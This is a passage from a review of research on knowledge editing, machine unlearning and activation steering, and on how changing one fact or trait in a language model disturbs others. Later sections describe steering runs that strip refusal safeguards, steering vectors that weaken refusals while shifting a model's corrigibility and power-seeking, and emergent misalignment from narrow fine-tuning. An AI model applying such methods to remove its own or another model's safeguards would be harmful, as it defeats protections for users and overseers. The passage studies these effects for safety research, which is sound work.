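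The newer methods withstand considerably more edits in their developers' own tests. The method in *Norm Anchors* completed all 20,877 CounterFact edits without collapsing, although the edited model became noticeably worse at recognising paraphrases. *BetaEdit* still worked at 10,000 edits, and so did older methods once its developers added a term that protects earlier edits. According to *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), methods that normalise their updates preserve general abilities over long series of edits because each update stays small and interferes little with the rest. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts and shows examples that survive 20,000 edits. In those examples, the older methods failed mainly on the earliest edits, as the derivation predicts.

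Specificity also depends on whether edits are made all at once or in a series. MEMIT left GPT-J with a specificity of 73.7% after inserting 10,000 facts at once, but 63.6% after inserting only 2,000 in a series of batches. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) presents a procedure that makes a series of edits equivalent to a single batch. It preserved language understanding through 10,000 edits, while methods that only penalise interference with earlier edits could still deteriorate after several thousand.

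These results weaken Hu and colleagues' claim that superposition is the fundamental reason for failure. The overlaps in an unedited GPT-J or Llama 3 are the same under every editing method, yet the number of edits a model tolerates ranges from a few dozen to about 20,000. Overlap helps explain which facts an edit disturbs, but whether the disturbance eventually ruins the model depends heavily on how the engineer calculates and combines the changes.

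### When a high score hides a poor edit

Most of these scores compare probabilities, and a model can assign the right answer a higher probability without being able to write a sensible sentence. After only 2,000 edits, Suresh and Hariharan measured 99% efficacy, but their edited models often wrote incoherent text. They found a possible bug in the published text-generation code, and avoiding it brought the unedited models' scores closer to the reported ones. The edited models still wrote badly, so the editing itself may have caused some of the incoherence.

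*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares the customary tests with an evaluation closer to real use. Every edit starts from the original model, so interference from earlier edits can't accumulate. On a set of question-and-answer edits, ROME's success rate was 95.5% under the customary tests and 58.5% under the realistic one. For reworded questions, it was 74.4% and 41.1%, respectively. MEMIT's success rate fell similarly, from 92.9% to 55.2%.

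If four in ten edits fail by a realistic standard before any interference has built up, a high score after a series of 10,000 edits may overstate what the method has achieved. And some failures blamed on entanglement could be edits that never worked properly.

### Consequences that don't follow

A good edit must also change some other facts. If Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, he now plays in a different league and probably lives in a different country. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these implied changes ripple effects. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses the term in the opposite sense, for side effects that a method should eliminate, and Baser and colleagues use it for unintended changes in general.

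Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark of about 5,000 edits with six kinds of test. Suppose the engineer gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Four kinds of test check that the change spreads:

- Carminowe should now have Prince as a sibling, because the relation works both ways.
- A question about the professions of Prince's siblings should take Carminowe's profession into account.
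- A question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should include Carminowe.
- The edit should also hold for Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name.

The other two check that it stops. Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sister, and his mother should stay the same.

Three prominent editing methods, tested on five language models, usually changed the targeted fact but performed poorly on most of the six criteria. Larger models did better, while edits to well-known subjects caused more logical errors. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that models had the most trouble with questions requiring two steps of inference, and that performance fell further as the number of steps rose.

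The key-and-value formula suggests why. ROME attaches the new value to the key for "Prince". A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records has a different subject, so its key may overlap very little with the edited one, in which case the model doesn't retrieve the new brother. Even a simple reversal can fail for this reason. Meng and colleagues point out that MEMIT has to store "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as separate items.

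An edit therefore spreads between facts with similar keys, which needn't be logically connected. Editing Mayakovsky's native language is predicted to change Bukovsky's too, though one doesn't depend on the other. An edit to Messi's team, however, may leave his league unchanged, even though the league depends on the team. Reducing the overlap between keys would help with the first problem but not the second.

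*MEMOIR* (2025) tests GRACE, which takes confinement to an extreme by leaving the model's weights unchanged and storing edits separately. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 after 7,000 edits to Llama 3. WISE also uses separate memory, and MEMOIR is the paper's own method.

| Method | Edited questions | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
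| AlphaEdit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| WISE | 0.59 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| GRACE | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

GRACE answered every edited question correctly and disturbed nothing else, but it failed on more than two-thirds of the rewordings. An insurance company that repaired a privacy leak this way would refuse to give a man his former wife's address when he first asked, but might give it to him when he rephrased the request. MEMOIR's scores show that an edit can carry over to rewordings without affecting unrelated questions. Edits carry over less easily to logical consequences, which the table doesn't cover.

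On Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results. The model can then combine that fact with other information stored in its weights when it generates an answer. The model still made many mistakes, and the correction lasts only as long as the statement stays in the prompt.

### From facts to constraints

The derivation holds whatever W stores. A change to one key's value reaches every overlapping key in the layer, whether that key helps the model name a capital city or recognise a suspicious request. One result suggests that editing facts can also damage constraints. Suresh and Hariharan tested their edited models on XSTest, a set of unsafe requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that only sound unsafe. Llama 3 8B's score held until about 5,000 factual edits and then dropped sharply. Its general abilities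 declined over the same stretch, so the drop may be part of a broader breakdown rather than specific damage to its refusals.

The numerical limits are harder to transfer to constraints. A limit of 5,000 or 20,000 edits refers to separate facts, and ROME needs a fact's subject to find its key. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements by taking the key from the last token of the phrase that describes an action, which is possible when the sentence contains such a phrase. A privacy constraint has no single subject or action phrase, so a repair might need many keys, and nobody can say how many factual edits it would equal.

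Fang and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's projection could strengthen a model's safety without weakening its other abilities, but they didn't test this. To use it on the leaking assistant, an engineer would have to list the keys to preserve, including those for customers who ask for their own addresses. If the stranger's key lies entirely within the directions spanned by those customers' keys, the projection removes the whole repair.

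She would also find it harder to tell whether the repair covered all the cases it should. Cohen and colleagues could generate their tests from Wikidata, a public database that lists Prince's relatives and their professions. No comparable database lists the requests that count as attempts to obtain a customer's address, so someone has to decide which requests the repair should cover before anyone can test whether it does.

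## Does entanglement cause the damage? Evidence from unlearning

In the editing experiments, changing one fact tended to disturb other facts with similar internal representations. But nobody varied how much a model's facts overlapped and checked whether the damage changed too. A recent unlearning experiment comes much closer to doing that.

### The trade-off and three methods

Suppose a developer wants a language model to forget biology. Her forget set contains biology articles, and her retain set contains articles on other subjects. She can track the model's loss on both sets. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss rises by 0.4, the model typically gives the right token about a third less probability than before (e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67). Ideally, the loss rises on the forget set and stays the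 same on the retain set.

Pushing a model harder to forget usually raises both its loss on the material to be forgotten and its loss on the material to be kept. Each choice of settings gives one pair of losses, and the best pairs form a curve called the retain-forget frontier. Researchers compare whole curves, or points with equal forgetting, because a single run can look harmless only because the model forgot very little.

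The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, note that this also disrupts unrelated knowledge. Three newer methods are designed to limit the disruption.

Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) minimises

L = CE(retain) − λ · CEw(forget)

where CE is the average loss, λ sets how much forgetting counts, and CEw multiplies each token's loss by p^α. With α = 0.1, a token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.99, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a weight of 0.50. The method therefore pushes hardest on what the model knows best and eases off as the model forgets it.

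Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) minimises

L = CE(retain) − λ · √[(1/N) · Σ (θi − θ0,i)²]

where N is the number of weights and θ0 holds their values before unlearning. The forget set doesn't appear in this formula. The model keeps practising the retained text while its weights move as far as possible from where they started, and whatever it doesn't practise tends to decay.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations at one chosen layer. In simplified form, it minimises

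L = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + a · ‖h(retain) − h0(retain)‖²

where h is the activation, h0 is the original model's activation on the same text, u is a random direction, and c and a are constants. When the model reads biology, the later layers receive something close to noise. When it reads anything else, they should receive what they always did. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes much of RMU's effect to this noise, and not to any removal of the knowledge itself.

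### Why the earlier evidence was indirect

The main parts of an unlearning experiment are the model, the data and the algorithm. Until recently, researchers who studied entanglement varied only the data or the algorithm.

*TOFU* (2024), a benchmark built on invented authors, gave an early sign that unlearning also harms a model's answers about similar material. When researchers made Llama-2-7B forget 5% of the authors, its answers about the other invented authors deteriorated quickly. Its answers about real authors deteriorated too, but less.

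*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) looks at connections between the facts in the forget set. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more easily, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model, the correlation turned negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, so better-connected facts were now less likely to survive. The paper attributes this to such facts sharing weights with many others in the forget set, which means each step of gradient ascent changes those weights again. Here sharing made the removal more thorough, much as overlap carried a correction from the stranger to the false courier in the worked example. The relationship is weak, however, since even the strongest negative average reported, −0.25, accounts for only about 6% of the variation. After another unlearning method,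 the correlation shrank but stayed positive.

The closest earlier test of damage to retained data used image classifiers. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measured how far a model mixes the forget and retain sets in its last layer before the output:

ES = (spread within the retain set + spread within the forget set) / ½[(μR − μ)² + (μS − μ)²]

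Here μR and μS are the average positions of the retain and forget sets, μ is the average of all the data, and each spread is a variance. A high score means the two sets overlap. For example, if the retained images lie at 0 and 2 on a line and the images to forget lie at 4 and 6, both spreads are 1 and the score is 2/4, or 0.5. If the images to forget lie at 1 and 3 instead, the spreads are the same but the score rises to 2/0.25, or 8.

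Zhao and colleagues built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement scores. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the average scores were about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. They compared each unlearned classifier with one retrained from scratch without the forget set. Every algorithm matched the retrained classifier less closely when the score was high. Methods that teach the model wrong labels for the images to forget did especially badly, probably because the model also gives those wrong labels to retained images close to the mislabelled ones.

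In this experiment, the low and high scores came from different images in the same kind of classifier. Images that lie deep among the retained data may also be more typical or easier to recognise, and either property could affect how hard they are to remove. The same paper reports that unlearning gets harder when the model has memorised the images to forget, so entanglement is not the only property of a forget set that affects difficulty. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that keeps the data fixed and changes the model.

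### Six models with different amounts of sharing

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, did this with six small language models. Each had 254 million weights in 16 layers and was trained on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science were grouped as adjacent topics, and everything else was the retain set.

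The researchers changed how the models stored biology by using Selective Gradient Masking, a training method from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). The method reserves a small part of every layer for one subject. In these models, the biology subnetwork had 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. The masking rule depends on the input text.

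| Text | While the model reads it | Weights the update changes |
|---|---|---|
| All biology articles | The whole network is active | Only the biology subnetwork |
| A random 10% of other text | The biology subnetwork is switched off | Only the rest of the network |
| The remaining 90% of other text | The whole network is active | All weights |

For a biology article, the training program calculates the gradient for every weight as usual, then sets it to zero outside the reserved subnetwork. The article therefore changes only the weights in that subnetwork. The training in the second row teaches the rest of the network to work without those weights.

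Shilov and colleagues finish by setting the reserved weights to zero, which removes the model's knowledge of the subject. Wybitul and colleagues left them in place, because they wanted every model to keep its knowledge of biology but to differ in how much structure biology shared with other subjects. They used masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the training steps and trained normally before that. Scattering the masked steps at random would have separated the subjects substantially even at a low percentage, because once a subnetwork specialises in a subject, further text on that subject mainly changes that subnetwork, even without masking.

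To check that the models really differed, the researchers averaged each passage's final-layer activations into a single point and compared the clouds of points for different subjects. They used three measures:

- The variance entanglement score is the one that Zhao and colleagues introduced.
- Maximum mean discrepancy compares the average positions of two clouds after a transformation that also makes differences in their shape count.
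- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto 512 random lines and calculates how far the points of one would have to move to match the other.

All three showed biology moving away from the other subjects as masking increased. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, dividing the six models into three with less separation and three with more. The late start may have limited the effect in the first group, because the learning rate shrinks towards the end of training and late updates change the weights less. The retain and adjacent topics, which masking treated alike, also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology and the retain set did.

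### The damage at equal forgetting

Wybitul and colleagues then applied WGA, WDR and RMU to all six models, without giving the algorithms any information about the biology subnetwork. They tried four to six settings per method, ran each with five random seeds, and stopped once the loss on biology slightly exceeded that of a model trained without biology articles. The table compares the most separated models with the unmasked one when the biology loss of each had risen by 0.4.

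| Method | Damage to retained text | Damage to adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times less | About 4 times less |
| WDR | About 1.3 times less, with overlapping errors | Less on average, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times less | No clear difference |

The WGA result is the clearest. The unmasked model suffered the most damage at every level of forgetting, and the curves split into the same two groups as the entanglement measures. Separation also reduced damage on the adjacent topics, which makes the result more convincing because no method protected those topics by training on them.

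With WDR, the curves were so close together that the difference could be chance. The researchers don't explain why the effect is weaker. One possible reason is that WDR never pushes against biology directly, so less pressure spills over into other subjects.

With RMU, the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones, although its entanglement scores put it in the other group. RMU did far less damage than the other methods, with about a hundredth of WDR's damage to retained text. In this experiment, switching from WDR to RMU therefore helped much more than separating the subjects. The comparison overstates RMU's advantage if RMU mostly hides knowledge, because loss can rise whether knowledge is hidden or deleted.

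### What else masking may have changed

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. They changed the training procedure, which changed the entanglement and possibly other things.

The most obvious of these is location. Masking is meant to concentrate a subject in a few weights, so the separated models differed both in how much biology overlapped with other subjects and in how compactly they stored it. Compact storage might limit damage by itself if the updates fell mainly on those few weights. The experiment with planted personal data gives some reason to doubt this, because practical unlearning methods mostly missed the weights that held the data. But those weights were scattered at random, and updates may be more likely to fall on the right weights when they make up a whole attention head.

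The rule for the random 10% of other text could also matter, because it trains the rest of the network to work while the biology subnetwork is off. That training should help the model tolerate damage to the subnetwork, whether or not its representations of biology and history overlap. A useful control would be a model trained with the same masking, but with a random 3.7% of articles in place of biology. It would also learn to work without the subnetwork, but biology would stay mixed with everything else.

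There was also only one trained model at each level of masking. Only the unlearning was repeated across the five seeds, so the reported errors don't include variation between training runs. If masking had no effect, the three more separated models would still take the first three places under WGA by chance one time in twenty. The 20% exception under RMU may also be due to chance variation in training.

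The models also started from different losses. Wybitul and colleagues measured each one against its own starting point, which is reasonable, but a 0.4 rise in loss may represent different amounts of lost knowledge depending on how well the model knew biology at the start. The results all come from small models and a single subject.

Even so, this is the best evidence so far that sharing causes collateral damage, because the damage changed while the data and algorithms stayed the same. It supports the critics of flattening on that point. But a fourfold change in damage under two methods is far from showing that shared storage makes clean removal impossible.

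### A better algorithm for the same model

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that an algorithm can greatly reduce the damage from unlearning, at least in classifiers. If entanglement fixed the amount of damage, no algorithm could do much about it without changing how the model stores its knowledge. The paper divides the retained data into an adjacent set, which resembles the data to forget, and a remote set, which doesn't. Its method then works in two phases.

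The first phase forgets aggressively and protects only the remote set. It maximises the loss on the forget set, Lf, while keeping the loss on the remote set, Lrem, at its original value. To do this, it minimises

−Lf + λ·g + (μ/2)·g²

where g is the amount by which Lrem has moved from its original value and μ is a constant, usually 10. The multiplier λ starts at 0 and grows by μ·g after each step. If the remote loss stays 0.02 too high, λ rises by 0.2 each time, and the penalty keeps growing until the loss comes back down. This phase usually damages the adjacent set badly.

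The second phase repairs that damage. It calculates the gradient that would improve the adjacent set, then removes its components along the gradients for the forget and remote sets. For small steps, the update improves the adjacent set without changing the losses on the other two sets. In the example with two constraints, the change (2, −1.5) protected the customer in the same way.

Cheng and colleagues found that this projection wasn't enough, because it protects only the average loss on the forget set. Suppose the first phase leaves four forgotten images with a loss of 5 each. The second phase could turn these losses into 0, 0, 10 and 10. The average is still 5, but the classifier recognises two of the images again. The researchers therefore add a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between the old and new losses, which they calculate by sorting both lists and comparing them in order:

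W = √[(1/N) · Σ (old lossi − new lossi)²]

In the example, W is 5, although the average hasn't changed. Removing this penalty raised accuracy on forgotten test images from about 2% to about 14%.

In their main test, a classifier that sorted photographs into 20 broad categories had to forget aquarium fish, one of five kinds in the fish category. The table gives accuracy on test images for the methods that made the classifier forget most thoroughly.

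| Method | Aquarium fish (%) | Other fish (%) | Everything else (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| DELETE | 0.7 | 2.8 | 82.1 |
| GDR | 8.7 | 22.3 | 79.9 |
| SalUn | 3.0 | 34.9 | 71.8 |
| SCRUB | 7.0 | 54.8 | 75.4 |
| Two-phase method | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

The rival methods lost between 25 and 77 percentage points of accuracy on other fish, and the two-phase method lost fewer than 2. All of them started from the same classifier, so entanglement alone can't explain the difference. An average can also hide the damage. After DELETE, the classifier could hardly recognise fish, but its accuracy over all 99 retained kinds of object fell only from about 85% to 79%.

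The two-phase method's advantage varies with the network and the dataset. With a different network, accuracy on other fish was 89.6% after SCRUB and 89.5% after the two-phase method, so an ordinary method had already avoided most of the damage. On photographs of celebrities, the two-phase method lost about 15 points of accuracy on the adjacent images and left accuracy on the forget set at 25%.

A third test is closer to correcting a faulty constraint. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to call every sentence about LGBTQ people normal, including toxic ones, and then tried to remove the error. The share of toxic test sentences it called normal fell from 78% to 14%. But the share of harmless sentences about LGBTQ people it called normal also fell, from 95% to 86%.

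Some of the difficulty in these tests comes from the goal, which for Cheng and colleagues is to push accuracy on the forget set as low as possible. When they retrained a classifier from scratch without any aquarium fish, it still put 38% of the omitted images in the fish category, presumably because aquarium fish look like fish. Reducing that figure to zero goes beyond undoing the training, and it conflicts with recognising other fish, regardless of where the network stores them.

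The two-phase method also needs a list of what to protect. It tolerated mistakes in that list, such as placing a fifth of the adjacent images in the remote set, and it worked when the researchers picked the adjacent images automatically by their similarity to the forgotten ones. Finding sentences that resemble a privacy violation but should stay allowed is harder than finding similar images. Cheng and colleagues did not test language models that write text.

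### When one question belongs to both sets

Most unlearning tests cover the forget set and the retain set separately. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) combines them. Its simplest version joins a question about Harry Potter, which the model should have forgotten, to one about an unrelated novel, which it should still answer.

The researchers measured how much of the original model's answer to the second question survived. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter, the score was 0.31 when the second question stood alone and 0.14 when it followed a Harry Potter question. They report scores two to three times lower for joined questions on this dataset and on one about famous people. They give no such score for the original model on joined questions, so some of the drop may come from having to answer two questions at once.

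A second test avoids that problem. The researchers took multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and replaced one wrong option with a term from the forgotten material, leaving the right answer unchanged. An algebra question, for example, might offer three numbers and the name of a viral protein. After RMU had removed hazardous biology, this change lowered accuracy from 61% to 50%. After gradient ascent, it made little difference, with accuracy going from 57.8% to 58.5%.

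RMU thus disturbed general knowledge whenever a forgotten term appeared nearby, which fits the view that it injects noise in response to such terms. In Wybitul and colleagues' experiment, however, it did less damage than the other two methods, even on adjacent topics. A low average loss over whole articles evidently doesn't guarantee good answers to questions that mention the forgotten subject.

BLUR also tested whether forgetting lasts. Further training on harmless text brought back some of the supposedly removed knowledge, and usually more when the text was closely related to what the model had forgotten.

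Some questions belong to both the forget set and the retain set. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking a model that should have forgotten how to make biological weapons whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botulinum toxin is both a medicine and a possible weapon. Because the question doesn't clearly belong to one set or the other, the developer has to decide what a good answer would be before anyone can call a bad one collateral damage. She would still have to decide this if the model stored its knowledge of weapons and medicine in different weights.

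### Removing knowledge and removing a behaviour

Barez and colleagues think such cases limit how useful unlearning can be for safety. They consider it most promising for deleting specific, identifiable data, such as a person's records. A fact about biology may be spread over many training texts, which makes it harder to remove. Abilities that come from combining pieces of knowledge are the hardest to remove, because no particular example taught them and the model may rebuild them from what remains.

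They place a model's values in this last group. They regard value alignment as an emergent property of everything a model knows and can do, and conclude that removing selected knowledge can't reliably change it. Barez and colleagues base this on a review of the field and ran no experiment comparing the removal of a fact with the removal of a behaviour. Their own definition of unlearning covers both. Cheng and colleagues' toxicity test suggests that unlearning can sometimes correct a faulty judgement, though their classifier made only one kind of judgement and the correction had a noticeable downside.

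The insurance assistant shows why a behaviour is harder to unlearn. To remove its leaks, an engineer would need a forget set of conversations in which it gave an address to the wrong person, and a retain set in which it gave the same address to the right one. The two sets would differ mainly in who was asking, so they would probably be highly entangled by any of the measures above.

Removing knowledge can even weaken a constraint. Barez and colleagues warn that if a model loses its detailed understanding of security flaws, it may no longer recognise and avoid similar flaws in new situations. Similarly, an assistant that has unlearned how fraudsters obtain addresses may fail to detect that it is talking to a fraudster.

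## Do safety constraints behave as facts do?

Most of the editing and unlearning experiments changed what a model knows. Researchers who want to change how it behaves have often used steering, which leaves the weights unchanged. Steering a trait and editing a fact are different operations, so any comparison between them is rough, but both kinds of experiment can measure how much else changes when an engineer changes one thing.

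### Steering one trait and watching the others

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) applied five steering methods to three chat models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B). They steered the models to hallucinate less in one set of runs and to show less social bias in another. In a third set, they made the models comply with harmful requests to test how robust the safeguards were. They did not steer towards more refusal, because earlier work had found that this makes a model refuse everything.

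After each intervention they measured nine areas of behaviour on 18 datasets. These were refusal, two kinds of hallucination, two kinds of bias, reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and a group of social behaviours that includes flattery and favouring the developer's own products. The entanglement score summarises the changes in every area except the one they steered:

entanglement = √[(1/n) · Σ (steered score − original score)²]

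where n is the number of datasets in those other areas. Suppose steering changes three scores by −12, +3 and 0 percentage points. The squares add up to 153, their mean is 51, and the entanglement is about 7.1 points. Squaring gives large changes more weight and removes the sign, so an improvement raises the score just as a deterioration does.

In an appendix, Siu and colleagues therefore separate the squares of harmful changes from the squares of beneficial ones. In the example, the harmful share is 144/153, or 94%. Their own data contain 990 side effects, excluding political views, where neither direction is harmful in itself. Of these, 515 were harmful, 343 beneficial and 132 zero. Harmful changes made up 52% of the side effects by number but 84.3% of the squared total.

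The table shows the entanglement in percentage points, averaged over methods and models, with the harmful share in brackets.

| Behaviour watched | Refusal removed | Hallucination steered | Bias steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
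| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |
| Honesty | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |

By these rounded figures, the first column of results accounts for about 72% of the squared total. In those runs the researchers were removing a safeguard, which is an attack rather than a repair. In the other two columns, the harmful share is about 78%. Most of the damage from attempted repairs is therefore still real, but the repairs caused much less of it than removing the safeguard did.

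The last two columns are more useful to an engineer who wants to correct one constraint. Steering against hallucination or bias changed refusal by less than a point and reasoning by about a point, but changed moral judgement by 6.9 and 3.4 points. Constraints seem to disturb each other more than they disturb reasoning. This may be partly because the researchers discarded any setting that changed the model's output on ordinary instructions too much. Several of the social tests also had only about 110 prompts, so one changed reply moves the score by 0.9 points, and the formula counts even arbitrary changes.

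The repairs were weak. Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. On Gemma, four of the five methods made hallucination worse on average. A method can have small side effects just because it barely changes its target, so Siu and colleagues also divide the improvement by the entanglement. For hallucination, the best ratio was 1.76, on Llama.

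### Side effects that depend on the method

Two methods aimed at the same behaviour in the same model often had different side effects, which suggests that side effects don't come only from how a model stores its constraints. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to invent fewer facts, one method also made it contradict supplied documents less often, while another made it do so more often.

The models also differed. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left. Steering for moral judgement improved Llama's by up to 21.2%, but two of the methods that improved it also made the model more biased. Repairing one kind of bias in Qwen could worsen the other.

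Entanglement also depended on the settings. It often more than doubled without the rule that protected ordinary output. Steering only when a prompt resembled the target behaviour reduced the side effects, though not reliably. One attempt to reduce hallucination in Llama with this method still made the model more biased, less moral and more likely to comply with harmful requests.

The pattern is similar in model editing, where the same stored facts survived a few dozen edits with one method and thousands with another. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition causes the entanglement. But they did not vary how much the constraints overlap, which Wybitul and colleagues did for biology, so their benchmark measures how far side effects reach but does not identify the cause.

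### Taking the harm out of a steering vector

A side effect of steering might be inseparable from the intended effect, or it might come from a part of the steering vector that the intended effect doesn't need. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tested this on three models. Their vectors changed how far a model accepts human correction, how much it seeks power, and how much it claims to be self-aware. The steered models also complied with harmful requests more often, though none of the vectors was aimed at refusals.

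Earlier work by the same group found that the damage depends on how much the steering vector overlaps with a direction known to control refusal. Constraints behave like facts in this respect, since the similarity of two facts' internal states also predicted how much editing one would disturb the other. The overlap finding suggests an obvious remedy, which is to subtract the part of the steering vector that lies along the refusal direction.

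That remedy did little. Li and Kasneci therefore let an optimiser search for a better direction, r, with length 1. The corrected vector is

v\* = v − (r·v) r

where v is the original steering vector. The search has three aims. The steered model should refuse harmful requests at least as readily as the unsteered one, its replies should show the intended trait as strongly as before, and it should not refuse more harmless requests. The last two are constraints with adjustable penalties, as in the two-phase unlearning method.

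The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the three traits and seven kinds of attack.

| Condition | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original steering vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing the learned direction undid nearly all the damage on Llama and more than reversed it on the Qwen models. The correction also worked against three kinds of attack not used in the optimisation. After the correction, the intended effect was 105% of its original size on the smaller Qwen model, 113% on Llama and 88% on the larger Qwen model. False refusals hardly changed on ordinary requests, but on harmless requests that sound dangerous they rose by up to about 4 points on Llama.

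In the figures below the unsteered level, the corrected vector may be strengthening refusal as well as no longer weakening it, because the optimiser's objective rewards a model for refusing more than it did originally. The experiment shows that an engineer can have the trait without the loss of safety, but not that the original vector was a sum of two independent parts, one useful and one harmful.

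Li and Kasneci found the same pattern in further tests on Llama. When they dropped the limit on false refusals, false refusals rose 13.2 points above the unsteered level. When they dropped the requirement to preserve the trait, steering weakened the trait by 1.34 points on a ten-point scale instead of strengthening it by 1.68. When they dropped both, false refusals rose by 50.4 points. They conclude that the harmful component is separable but "tightly entangled" with what produces the trait and appropriate refusals.

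Removing more directions didn't help much. In one test on the smaller Qwen model, removing a two-dimensional subspace reduced successful attacks slightly more than removing one direction, but it halved the intended effect. Removing four- or eight-dimensional subspaces reduced successful attacks no more than removing one direction did.

The engineer could therefore make a clean repair, but had to specify what it should preserve. The best direction also differed from the one researchers already associated with refusal. Similarly, the layers that causal tracing identified were often a poor guide to editing facts.

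### Side effects that improve safety

Overlap between constraints can also help. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that applies steering during training. The engineer fine-tunes a model on data that would teach it a bad trait, such as flattery, while adding the direction for that trait to the model's activations. Because the added direction already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less to produce it. After training, the engineer uses the model without the added direction.

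Tang and colleagues tried this with sycophancy and hallucination on three models, at 13 strengths from 0 to 3. They tracked three safety benchmarks, the trait itself, coherence and general knowledge. The table shows how the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark, HarmBench, changed between strengths 0 and 3, and how often the model still showed the trait at strength 3. All figures are percentages.

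| Model | Hallucination: harmful requests | Trait remaining | Sycophancy: harmful requests | Trait remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0 → 22.0 | 94.6 | 8.2 → 11.9 | 27.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3 → 4.4 | 77.3 | 20 → 14 | 59.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2 → 6.3 | 70.0 | 48 → 48 | 76.4 |

Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the safety gain came at steering strengths of 1.25 or less, where every model still hallucinated in more than 96% of the tests. General knowledge and coherence stayed almost constant, so an engineer who checked only those would have missed the effect.

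Most of the side effects improved safety, but some reduced it. On Llama, steering against sycophancy raised the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench by 3.7 points. On the larger Qwen model, it raised compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest from 42% to 59% but left the HarmBench score unchanged. The smaller Qwen model also got slightly worse on XSTest but improved on the other two benchmarks. An engineer who used only one benchmark could have concluded that the same repair was harmful, harmless or beneficial, depending on the benchmark.

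The improvement also depends on the starting point. Without steering, the models trained on hallucination data complied with far more harmful requests than the models trained on sycophancy data (61% versus 8% on Llama). Learning to make things up had apparently weakened the models' refusals, and the steering may mainly have prevented that damage. Each result comes from a single training run, without confidence intervals, so the smaller differences could be chance.

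### When a narrow fault spreads

The hallucination data resemble a more general problem called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly on subjects the training didn't cover. Betley and colleagues described this in 2025 in models they had trained to write insecure code.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found the same effect when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. They tested the model on a separate set of general safety prompts and had two other language models judge the replies. The original model misbehaved on none of the prompts, but after one pass through the financial data it misbehaved on 40%.

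Changes to facts rarely spread like this. In the ripple-effect tests, models often failed to update even the facts that an edit logically implied. But here a model trained on wrong answers about personal finance also changed its conduct elsewhere, as if it had learned a general disposition as well as the answers.

One explanation is that many kinds of misbehaviour depend on a few shared features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, who found "persona features" whose activity predicts misaligned behaviour. Strengthening these features caused the misbehaviour, and weakening them reduced it.

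### Blocking the shared features

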